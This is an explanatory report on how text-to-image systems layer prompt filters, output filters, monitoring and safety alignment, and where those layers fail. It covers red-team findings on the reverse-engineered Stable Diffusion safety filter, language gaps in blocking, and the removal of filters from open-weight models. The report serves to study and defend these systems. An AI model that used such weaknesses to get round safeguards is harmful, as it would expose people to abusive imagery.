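# Layered safety defences in text-to-image systems: how filters and safety alignment work together, and how they fail together

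## What stands between a request and the picture a user sees?

A text-to-image system is software that makes a picture from a written request. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 4, 2026) that its image tools were making 4 billion pictures a week. Two months earlier, it had reported more than 3 billion a week in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

Software that can draw a birthday card can also draw a sexual picture of a real person or a recruitment poster for a terrorist group, so developers add safeguards. Some check the request before any drawing starts, some change what the software tends to draw, and others check the finished picture. Each misses some cases, so developers use several together.

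The generator is the model that turns a text request, sometimes with uploaded images, into a picture. The system is the product the user interacts with, which includes the generator and every check and rewriting step around it. A layer is any safeguard in the system that can block, change or discourage a harmful picture. If the generator draws a forbidden picture and a filter blocks it, the generator has failed but the system has worked, so testing the generator alone can give very different results from testing the whole system.

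### How a generator makes a picture

Diffusion is the dominant method of image generation, according to *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), which lists Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen as examples. These generators typically join a text encoder to a denoising network (*Show-o2*, 2025). The text encoder turns the request into long lists of numbers, and requests with similar meanings get similar numbers. The denoising network starts from random noise, like the static on an old television. At each step it estimates which part of the image is noise and removes some of it, while the numbers from the text encoder steer the estimate towards a picture that fits the words.

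A generator usually needs only a few dozen steps to turn noise into a picture. Black Forest Labs, which publishes downloadable generators, uses 50 steps in the sample code on its *FLUX.2 dev* model card and says 28 can be a good compromise. The code also fixes a seed, a number that determines the starting noise. The same words give a different picture with another seed, so a check of the words alone cannot establish exactly what the generator will draw.

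Other generators work more like language models. They treat a picture as a sequence of tokens, small pieces from a fixed visual vocabulary, and predict one token after another. This lets one model handle both text and pictures. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) describes several designs for combining the two. In some, a single network predicts both text and image tokens. In others, a single network handles both but uses diffusion for the picture. In a third group, a language model interprets the request and passes its internal representation to a separate diffusion model.

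DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 used diffusion, but in March 2025 OpenAI introduced an autoregressive image generator (one that predicts token by token) inside the GPT-4o chat model itself. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists the abilities this added, which were transforming uploaded images, producing pictures that pass for photographs, and following long instructions that include written text and diagrams. OpenAI treated each ability as a source of new risk. It wrote that without safeguards, the model could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them, or provide schematics for making weapons.

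### What the policies forbid

A layer enforces a policy that defines what counts as harmful. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives a fairly typical list. (A system card is a developer's description of a product's risks, tests and safeguards.) OpenAI tests for sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, and violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Another group includes religious satire and fabricated or compromising pictures of real people. Black Forest Labs lists child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate imagery among the risks it addressed before releasing FLUX.2.

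OpenAI now applies a separate biological policy to everything that enters or leaves its image models. In testing for the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a limited number of them accurate enough to be potentially helpful.

Few of these rules ban a subject outright. The March 2025 policy generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional settings but aimed to prevent photorealistic gore in certain contexts. It allowed hateful symbols in critical or educational pictures that did not praise an extremist agenda. The rules also change over time. OpenAI had tried to stop its DALL·E models from drawing any public figure, but with GPT-4o it allowed adult public figures, subject to its other rules, and let them opt out. In a developer's test results, "harmful"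 means against that developer's policy at the time, so results from two developers are comparable only as far as their policies match.

### Two requests on their way through the system

OpenAI describes four kinds of protection around ChatGPT Images 2.5: upstream refusals, input blocking, output blocking, and monitoring that continues after the user receives the picture. OpenAI's *image generation* guide for developers includes a request that the policy permits, for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The guide also uses a request for a poster that humiliates a coworker with insulting captions to show developers how to handle a blocked request.

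#### The prompt filter

Both requests first meet a prompt filter, a check on the request before any picture exists. OpenAI runs policy checks with a large language model at this point and refuses whatever the checks find in violation. The cat and the otter pass. The poster request states its purpose in plain words, so a check on the text has everything it needs to stop it, and the company saves the cost of drawing the picture. The weakness of the position is that there is no picture yet to check. If harmless words would lead this particular generator to a harmful image, the prompt filter has no direct evidence of it. (How such filters reach a decision, and what they miss, is a subject of its own.)

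#### The chat model

In ChatGPT, and in one of the two routes that OpenAI offers to outside developers, a chat model handles the request and uses the image generator as a tool. The chat model can refuse to start the generator, and OpenAI described these refusals in 2025 as a first line of defence. The chat model also rewrites the request. In OpenAI's example, the rewritten prompt makes clear that the otter wears the scarf, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is heartwarming. The generator works from the rewritten prompt, so filters placed before and after the rewrite check different texts.

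Rewriting a prompt can make the picture safer as well as better. *Gen-AI Safety Landscape* (Bavalatti, 2024) gives the example of a request for a lazy member of some ethnic group taking a nap, which a language model rewrites as a person relaxing in the afternoon. OpenAI similarly trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, in which the model reasons and uses tools before it draws, to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. Unlike a filter that receives one prompt at a time, the chat model can use earlier turns of the conversation, but it still can't check the finished picture.

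Developers can also bypass the chat model, and its ability to refuse a request, by using OpenAI's Image API, which sends prompts straight to the generator. OpenAI filters prompts and pictures on both routes, and lets developers choose between a standard and a less restrictive setting. The same generator can therefore have different protections in different systems.

#### Input blocking

Once a request reaches the image tool, it goes through a second check. OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, which handles both text and images and is trained to reason about the company's policies and the intent of a prompt. It checks all the text and every uploaded image that the tool receives. The cat and otter requests contain only text, but the user who requested the poster might also upload a photograph of the coworker and ask for a "funny" caption. If the photograph is an ordinary office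 portrait and the words are mild, only the two together suggest a problem. OpenAI says Images 2.5 analyses prompts and input images together to guard against malicious edits.

#### The generator itself

If no earlier safeguard has stopped the poster, the generator may well draw it. A plain diffusion generator has no step for refusing a request; it removes noise until it has produced a picture. Its output depends on its training, and developers intervene there too. OpenAI uses classifiers (models that sort material into categories) to reduce the harmful and sensitive material in its training data. Safety alignment, meaning training or steering that makes harmful pictures less likely, can go further and push the result towards something milder. The generator has no access to the user's account history, or to any information about the coworker beyond what the request contains.

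Some researchers place checks inside the image generation process. *InGuard* (2026) describes a system that sorts each prompt by risk, then blocks it, makes it safer, or lets it through. If the prompt is let through, the system inspects the partly generated picture in the generator's internal numerical form. Stopping a request at that stage saves at least half of the denoising steps.

#### The output filter

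An output filter then checks the finished picture before the user sees anything. In Images 2.5, the monitor that checked the inputs also runs this check. The output filter is the first layer that can examine the full result, so it can find content that the generator added to the cat picture without being asked.

However, a picture leaves out much of its context. A poster of a man with a rude caption looks much the same whether he is an invented character, a friend who is in on the joke, or a colleague who will find it on the office wall. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that some bullying would be apparent only to its target. Edits cause a related problem. Bavalatti explains that if a user uploads a photograph and asks for a demeaning change, a filter that examines only the result cannot compare it with the original. Bavalatti recommends a filter that receives the upload, the prompt and the result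 together. OpenAI does not specify in the Images 2.5 card whether its monitor has access to the prompt and the upload when it checks the output.

Systems usually block what their filters flag, but they can respond in other ways. According to Bavalatti, when DALL·E 3 produced a harmful result, the system resubmitted the prompt with a special flag, and the classifier then steered the denoising away from the kind of image that had triggered it. When OpenAI's current system blocks a request from a developer's application, it can report whether it blocked the input or the output and give a broad label such as "harassment", but it does not disclose the filters' internal labels and scores.

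#### Review after the fact

The last layer acts after the user has the picture. OpenAI reports that it monitors use both live and offline, and gives the most detail for biological risk. In that area, it says, reasoning models and human reviewers look for misuse, using the image monitor's findings as one signal, and the company suspends some accounts where it detects a continuing pattern. This layer can use past activity, which helps because one mocking poster may be a joke, but thirty about the same person in a week probably are not. However, review cannot take back a picture that someone has already saved.

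Review also depends on knowing who made the request. Many people use OpenAI's generators through another company's application, and OpenAI recommends but does not require that developers attach a scrambled identifier for each end user. Without it, OpenAI has much less information for distinguishing one persistent abuser from thousands of ordinary customers.

OpenAI also marks its pictures with metadata in an industry format called C2PA and with an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks help people work out where a picture came from, but do not stop anyone from making it.

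### The same kind of generator at home

Everything above assumes that the developer runs the generator on its own computers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The filters in a hosted service are separate programs around the generator, so someone who runs the model at home can leave them out or remove any that come with the software. The developer also has no account to suspend.

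Black Forest Labs offers both a hosted service and downloadable models. According to its *Responsible AI Development Policy*, the company filters prompts, uploads and outputs on the hosted service for unlawful content where the law requires it. For its most capable open models, it relies on licences that prohibit unlawful misuse. NVIDIA's page for one of the downloadable models, *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, advises users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls themselves, but a user who wants forbidden pictures has no reason to do so.

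When a model runs on a user's own computer, the only safeguards left are those the developer built into it before publishing it. Black Forest Labs (2026) reported that its safety training reduced vulnerabilities by 77–98% before release, and that standard moderation during deployment could remove most or all of what was left for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. Both the figures and the forecast come from the company itself. Even if they are accurate, the moderation works only where someone has turned it on.

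### How to count what gets through

Three measures describe how well a system works. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a layer catches. A false refusal occurs when the system blocks or refuses a request that the policy allows. The residual failure rate is the share of test requests that still result in the user seeing a harmful picture after all layers have acted. The counts below are invented for a simple system with a prompt filter, a generator and an output filter, tested with 1,000 forbidden and 1,000 permitted requests.

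| What happens to the request | Forbidden requests | Permitted requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| The prompt filter blocks it | 700 | 30 |
| The generator draws a harmful picture and the output filter blocks it | 160 | 0 |
| The generator draws a harmless picture and the output filter blocks it | 0 | 20 |
| The user sees a harmless picture | 100 | 950 |
| The user sees a harmful picture | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

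The prompt filter blocks 700 of the 1,000 forbidden requests, a recall of 70%. The generator draws harmful pictures for 200 of the remaining 300, and the output filter stops 160 of these, a recall of 80%. The other 100 requests end in harmless pictures, through safety alignment or by accident, and count towards neither filter's recall. Forty harmful pictures reach the user, a residual failure rate of 4% of all forbidden requests. The two filters also block 50 permitted requests between them, a false refusal rate of 5%.

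The same 40 pictures are 4% of the forbidden requests but 20% of the harmful pictures the generator drew, so the choice of denominator matters. The output filter's 80% recall also covers only pictures whose prompts the prompt filter let through. Its recall might be higher or lower on all the pictures the generator would have drawn without the prompt filter. OpenAI avoided this problem in its Images 2.0 tests by measuring both filters on the same set of harmful pictures, including those whose prompts the prompt filter would have stopped. Its "remaining undetected" figure is the share of that set that both filters missed, which is a different measure from the residual failure rate.

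A residual failure rate means little without the false refusal rate, because a system that refused every request would have no failures and would be useless. OpenAI tracked both in 2025, with separate scores for output that broke its policy and for refusals of requests that complied with it. Whether a particular refusal was a mistake is often debatable. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Issue*, a user complained that the system had blocked a picture of two women in goth make-up hosting an aerobics programme. The system blocked it at the output stage as "sexual", on the less restrictive setting, although the user said ChatGPT always allowed such requests. This is one person's complaint, and whether the block was a mistake depends on the picture, which the user never saw.

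The 4% in the table applies to requests that a tester chose because they were forbidden. Ordinary users mostly ask for harmless pictures, so the rate in real use should be far lower. OpenAI warns that its test prompts do not show how often forbidden requests arise in real use. But if even one picture in a million were harmful and got past every layer, a service that makes 4 billion pictures a week would still show users 4,000 harmful ones.

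## How do prompt and output filters decide, and what do they miss?

A filter compares a prompt or a picture with something the developer has prepared, such as a list of words, a set of labelled examples or a written policy. Most filters turn the comparison into a score and block anything above a set threshold. Methods that use little computation run almost instantly but make crude mistakes, and more capable methods take longer.

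### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simplest prompt filter blocks any request that contains a word or phrase on a list of forbidden terms. The child-protection organisation Thorn offers services, including image generators, a list of more than 37,000 terms connected with child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in several languages (Safer by Thorn, *Trust and Safety Resources*, 2020). Lists work best for things with fixed names. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's lists for DALL·E 3 included famous people and artists whose style users might want to copy.

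A developer can always tell why a word list blocked a prompt, but the list blocks a word regardless of how it is used. "Shoot" appears in requests for wedding photographs as well as for murders. A prompt for a poster humiliating a coworker might contain no word that anyone would think to ban.

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can take the surrounding words into account. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that OpenAI offers developers for free. The classifier gives each text a score and a yes-or-no flag in each of 13 categories.

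In tests from September 2024, OpenAI measured the classifier's accuracy on text using AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that are flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AUPRC summarises that trade-off over all possible thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. The classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Every broad category scored higher than its narrower subcategories. Perhaps the classifier is better at detecting a subject than at judging how a text treats it, although AUPRC also tends to be lower for categories with few examples in the test set.

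Classifiers also pick up accidental patterns from their training data. If a group's name appears mostly in hateful examples, the name alone can raise the hate score. To counter this, OpenAI wrote template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with either a demographic group or a random object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier version's average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

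Words with two meanings can still cause false positives. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a user reported that the classifier had flagged a harmless Portuguese message as violent, with a score of 35.6%. The user guessed that this happened because Portuguese uses the same verb for clocking in at work and for beating someone. The user now ignores the flag and blocks only messages that score above 50%.

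### Checks inside the text encoder

Another weakness of a general text classifier is that it wasn't trained on the particular image generator it protects. Some researchers therefore check the embedding, the numbers that the generator's own text encoder produces to guide the image, which should be better evidence than the words.

In practice, embeddings can make harmful and harmless prompts hard to tell apart. In *AEIOU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran more than 35,000 harmless and harmful prompts through CLIP, an OpenAI model that many generators use as their text encoder. The embeddings of the two groups overlapped considerably. For example, two sentences about a woman standing on a beach had similar embeddings, although only one described her as naked.

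Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how the encoder combines information. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and extract different information from the prompt. The encoder mixes their results, layer after layer, into one final embedding. If only a few heads respond strongly to the nudity, information about the beach, the sea and the pose can obscure their signal.

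AEIOU measures each attention head's output before the outputs are mixed. For each head, it finds the direction in the output that best distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. It then scores a new prompt by how far its outputs point in those directions. The heads specialised in different kinds of harm. One distinguished violent and hateful prompts, but not sexual ones, from harmless prompts, while another was clear only on violence. AEIOU was more than 95% accurate on every dataset in the study and at least ten times faster than the tools it was compared with, but those figures come from test prompts rather than ordinary traffic.

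### Language models that read the policy

All of these filters have the policy built in. If a developer decides to allow hateful symbols in history lessons, someone has to edit the list, or label new examples and retrain the classifier. A language model can instead take the written policy as input and reason about whether a request breaks it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI can update its policies faster this way than by retraining a classifier. The company often launches a new model under stricter rules and adjusts them as it learns how people use the model.

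OpenAI's image products seem to have moved toward language-model checks during 2026. In April, OpenAI described the first check on requests to Images 2.0 as "safety classifiers", whereas Images 2.5 uses language-model checks.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the best public figures on this kind of filter. It covers two downloadable models that label text. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model labelled the text correctly under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, and Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based both models, scored 52.2%. Accuracy on individual policies is higher than these scores suggest, because one error makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that was right 87% of the time on each of five unrelated policies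 would get all five right only about half the time.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples could still be more accurate than a model that reasons from the written policy, and recommends considering one for complex risks. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes lets it finish in the background while the user carries on. If these classifiers miss a harmful item, Safety Reasoner never examines it.

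### The first Stable Diffusion filter

Hash matching is a long-established way to check uploaded pictures. It compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with fingerprints of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists several hash-matching services for developers. But a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file, so an output filter has to classify it without a known match. Early output filters concentrated on nudity. The Decoder reported that OpenAI trained a classifier to detect "racy" pictures for DALL·E 3.

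The filter released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 worked differently. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out its design from its public code. The filter relied on CLIP, which converts both pictures and text into embeddings. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its matching caption similar embeddings, so the embedding of a word can serve as a rough detector for pictures of the thing it names.

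The developers had stored the embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts. When the generator finished a picture, the filter:

1. converted the picture into an embedding, *x*;
2. calculated the cosine similarity between *x* and each stored concept vector, *c*;
3. compared each result with that concept's own threshold, *t*;
4. blacked out the picture if any similarity was above its threshold.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so the rule was to block the picture if

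*x · c* / (|*x*| |*c*|) > *t*

for at least one of the 17 concepts.

Three further vectors, for "special care" concepts, made the filter stricter. If a picture was close to one of them, the filter lowered the thresholds for the other 17. Suppose that a concept's threshold was 0.20 and a picture scored 0.19. The filter would normally let it through. If the picture also resembled a special care concept, the threshold might drop to 0.18, and the filter would block it. (These numbers are invented.)

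The developers published the vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity. The special care concepts all represented children, but they only tightened the thresholds for sexual content, so even violence against children was outside the filter's scope. In the researchers' tests, the filter blocked no violence or gore.

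The filter also blocked pictures for strange reasons. It blocked 8 of 15 attempts to generate Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the same scene featured Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump, as well as some abstract images, near one of the forbidden concepts.

The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the words to spare users from explicit language. As a result, a company adding Stable Diffusion to its own product could easily assume, wrongly, that the "safety filter" covered violence. The company would not have learned otherwise from the official documentation, because most fields in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* read "More information needed".

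### What replaced it

Later filters cover more subjects, but some cover fewer for images than for text. OpenAI's free moderation classifier scores images in only six of its 13 categories, those covering self-harm, sexual content and violence. The categories for hate, harassment, illicit activity and sexual content involving minors apply only to text. A developer who relied on the classifier as an output filter would get no hate score for a racist cartoon. OpenAI's accuracy figures for it also cover only text.

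OpenAI's own image products now use the safety reasoning model described earlier. Developers can now cover violence by writing it into the policy instead of creating a new set of vectors. The results for Images 2.5 show how protection varies by subject. The table uses OpenAI's published figures for the larger of two sets of tests on GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the product's two generators. The last column divides blocked cases by all cases that were either blocked or ended with a harmful picture on screen.

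| Category | Blocked (% of prompts) | Harmful picture shown (% of prompts) | Share blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extremism | 15.4 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Sexual | 89.1 | 0.52 | 99% |
| Hate | 11.9 | 0.36 | 97% |
| Political | 9.2 | 0.35 | 96% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3 | 0.64 | 96% |
| Self-harm | 22.3 | 1.13 | 95% |
| Abuse | 25.4 | 1.69 | 94% |
| Other, such as religious satire | 23.9 | 1.64 | 94% |
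| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 10.2 | 2.86 | 78% |

The filters did best on sexual content, the original target of the Stable Diffusion filter, and worst on wrongdoing. One likely reason is that nudity is visible, while a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like any other diagram or document. The percentages cover the prompt and output filters together, and some are based on very few cases. Those for wrongdoing are consistent with 245 prompts, with 25 blocked and 7 harmful pictures shown. Those for extremism are consistent with just 39 prompts, with 6 blocked, so the 100% means little.

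### Filters in other languages

Most published tests use English prompts. *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation* (Pladet, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared English and Dutch prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 3. Pladet wrote 500 direct requests for violent pictures and 500 for sexual ones, and submitted them in both languages.

DALL·E 3 blocked 95% of the sexual requests in English and 94% in Dutch. Stable Diffusion blocked 58% in English and only 11% in Dutch. It blocked none of the violent requests in either language, as expected from its filter's design.

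DALL·E may have been consistent because it translated prompts into English before rewriting them. Stable Diffusion's filter examined only the picture, so its gap may instead come from the generator. A generator that understands Dutch poorly may draw something other than what the user asked for, leaving the filter with less to block. Pladet warns that a lower blocking rate need not mean more unsafe pictures, and in most of the comparisons it did not. The exception was a second set of sexual prompts on Stable Diffusion, where the system blocked less in Dutch and about 11% of the pictures it let through were unsafe, compared with 7% in English.

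Both systems are now old, and there is little newer evidence on how filters perform across languages. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI reported that its new classifier was more accurate than the previous one, especially outside English. Its 2026 documentation mentions gains across forty languages but gives no figure for any of them. OpenAI also tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that these scores do not directly measure how well the model applies a policy. The gap is a reason to suspect that filtering is weaker in Yoruba, but it cannot be used to estimate how much weaker.

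### Thresholds and base rates

Even an accurate filter can block far more permitted requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests (its recall) and blocks 2% of permitted ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 100,000 requests, the filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also blocks 1,998 of the 99,900 permitted ones. It therefore blocks about 21 permitted requests for each harmful one, and only 4.5% of the requests it blocks are harmful (its precision).

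The general formula is

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the base rate (the share of requests that are harmful), *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. On a test set that is half harmful and half permitted, the same filter would have a precision of 98%. Nothing about the filter has changed except the mix of requests.

A developer can reduce the false refusals by raising the threshold, but then more of the harmful requests get through. The table compares the filter above with an invented stricter setting, again for 100,000 requests.

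| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Permitted requests blocked | Permitted blocked per harmful blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 95% | 2% | 5 | 1,998 | 21 |
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 20 | 200 | 2.5 |

The better threshold depends on the harm and on what happens after a request is flagged. Accepting 15 more misses to avoid 1,800 refusals may be reasonable for mildly rude jokes, but not for child sexual abuse material. A developer can also keep the low threshold and send the 2,093 flagged requests, about 2% of the traffic, to a slower model or a human reviewer.

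A developer needs to know a filter's recall and precision to choose a sensible threshold, but makers of CSAM classifiers had long kept these figures private. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a CSAM classifier with a model card, which describes how it built and tested the model. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this the first model card for a CSAM classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety tools and has connected the classifier to one of them, highlights OpenAI's warning that precision on real traffic can be very different from precision on a test set.

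Some of the evidence comes from real traffic. In an evaluation on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). This implies that precision nearly doubled. Among companies that tried the classifier early, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and at invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These two figures measure different things, but both required data from real use.

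An overall recall figure can also hide large differences between groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. ROOST adds that results were weaker for the youngest children and that OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video.

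Rodriguez and colleagues write that if the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement, but they also credit the company for publishing the gap. Other makers of these classifiers have released no comparable figures, so customers cannot tell whether switching classifiers would protect those children better.

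## What does safety alignment change in the generator and its prompts?

Safety alignment changes the images a generator produces, whereas filters block its inputs or outputs. Developers can choose the generator's training data, edit its weights after training, correct an image during generation, or change the prompt before the denoising network uses it. In an open-weight model, only the first two are built into the weights that people download.

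### Filtering the training data

A generator trained without harmful pictures should be less able to produce them. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect. The team trained the same generator several times, changing only the training pictures, then gave each version 9,000 prompts for unsafe content and 1,000 harmless ones. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which also supplied computing power for the study.

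In the original collection, 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, and a classifier judged 20.6% of the resulting generator's output unsafe. Raising the unsafe share of the training data to 9.6% increased unsafe output to 26.4%, and removing every picture the classifier flagged reduced it to 16.6%. The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of 7.9 million, but 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. On the harmless prompts, every version produced about 1% unsafe pictures.

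Filtering had the clearest effect on nudity and sexual content, and no consistent effect on hate or self-harm. This is probably because a generator needs examples of naked bodies to draw them well, whereas it can depict humiliation by combining ordinary things.

The remaining 16.6% does not seem to come from unsafe pictures that the classifier missed. When the team kept only pictures that four classifiers all labelled safe, the figure was still 13.6%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the generator combines elements of individually safe pictures into unsafe scenes, a problem that also affects concept erasure. Changing the text encoder helped more. The filtered generator produced 14.7% unsafe output with ordinary CLIP and 9.6% with Safe-CLIP, a version retrained to treat unsafe prompts like safe ones.

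Later training can undo much of this. Developers usually fine-tune a generator, training it further on a smaller set of pictures. When the team fine-tuned the cleanest version on attractive, safe pictures, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because it became better at drawing everything. Developers therefore need to repeat their safety tests after fine-tuning, even if the new data is harmless.

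### Editing the weights

Concept erasure edits a generator's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. One of the best-known methods is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs only a text description of the concept and no extra training pictures, according to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026).

At each denoising step, the original generator can estimate the noise twice, once with a prompt that names the concept and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two estimates shows which way the name pulls the picture. ESD trains a copy of the generator to go the other way:

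new estimate for *c* = ε(*x*) − η[ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*)]

Here *x* is the partly denoised picture, *c* is the concept, ε(*x*) is the original generator's estimate with an empty prompt, and ε(*x*, *c*) is its estimate when the prompt names the concept. The number η sets the strength of the push. ESD has two main variants: ESD-x, mainly for art styles, changes only the cross-attention layers, which let the words influence the picture. ESD-u changes the other layers and is for broader concepts such as nudity, which can appear in a picture even when the prompt doesn't name them.

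Other methods calculate the new weights directly. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) solves an equation for cross-attention weights that give the concept's name the same effect as a substitute word or prompt, while disturbing other concepts as little as possible. This takes only a few seconds, according to *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026). Many erasure methods use the same neutral word or empty prompt as the substitute for every concept. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that choosing a suitable substitute for each concept did less damage to unrelated ones.

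Preference training shows the generator pairs of pictures and teaches it which to favour. In *AlignGuard* (2024), a language model writes unsafe prompts and safe versions that differ as little as possible, and the generator draws both. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method borrowed from language models. For each pair, DPO compares the new generator's denoising errors with the original's. In the usual version for diffusion models, the quantity that training reduces is

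loss = −log σ(β[(*r*ₛ − *n*ₛ) − (*r*ᵤ − *n*ᵤ)])

where *r* is the original generator's error, *n* is the new one's, and the subscripts mark the safe and unsafe pictures. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training responds to the difference. The loss falls as the generator gets better at the safe picture and worse at the unsafe one. Because the training prompt is the unsafe one, the generator learns to answer it with the safe picture.

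### Steering during denoising

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), from 2023, leaves the weights alone and corrects the picture as it forms. Diffusion generators already exaggerate the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt, so that the picture follows the words more closely. SLD subtracts a second difference, which points towards harmful content:

estimate = ε(*x*) + ω{ε(*x*, *p*) − ε(*x*) − μ[ε(*x*, *h*) − ε(*x*)]}

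*p* is the user's prompt, *h* is a text describing harmful content, and ω sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. The scaling μ varies across the picture's internal representation and is zero wherever the picture is not moving towards the content *h* describes.

One text represents many kinds of harm, so the correction is imprecise. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that weak steering leaves harmful content in place, while strong steering damages harmless parts of the picture. Zhao, Chen and colleagues measured both effects in a study of prompt rewriting described below. For sexual prompts, 78.6% of pictures were safe at SLD's weakest setting and 91.8% at its strongest. For everyday captions, the strongest setting produced less realistic pictures that matched the captions less closely.

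### Removing unsafe directions from the prompt

Prompt-level alignment acts on the request by refusing it, rewriting it or altering its numerical representation. SAFREE, which Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2024, does the last of these. It starts from a list of unsafe terms and finds the directions that their embeddings span, called the unsafe subspace. It then removes the part of a prompt's embedding that lies in those directions. In its basic form, this projection is

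*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

where *h* is the embedding of one token of the prompt and the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unsafe subspace.

*SteerDiff* (Zhang, He and Chen, 2024) moves the embeddings of unsafe phrases towards safe meanings. Zhang, He and Chen pair each unsafe phrase with a safe one, such as "killed" with "saved", and learn a matrix *W* that turns the unsafe phrase's embedding into the safe one's. When a detector finds an unsafe phrase with embedding *e*, SteerDiff replaces *e* with *kWe* + (1 − *k*)*e*, where *k* runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full change). SteerDiff uses the same matrix for every kind of harm, so it cannot, for example, reduce violence while leaving permitted nudity unchanged.

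SAFREE and SLD assume that unsafe prompts share something that one fixed correction can remove. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) tested that assumption on Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, which represents each term as 768 numbers. The test used 30 words or short phrases for each of seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence.

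#### How much unsafe terms have in common

Park and colleagues measured how widely the terms spread using effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions needed to describe a set of embeddings. If *pⱼ* is the share of the variation that lies along direction *j*,

effective rank = exp(−Σ *pⱼ* ln *pⱼ*)

Variation along a single direction gives an effective rank of 1, and variation spread evenly over ten directions gives 10. Single categories had an effective rank of around 22. The 210 terms together had an effective rank of 187.47, when the highest possible value was 209. (The two results do not quite fit together. By this formula, seven categories with a rank of 22 could reach only about 160 when pooled. Even 160 would be far too many directions for a compact subspace.)

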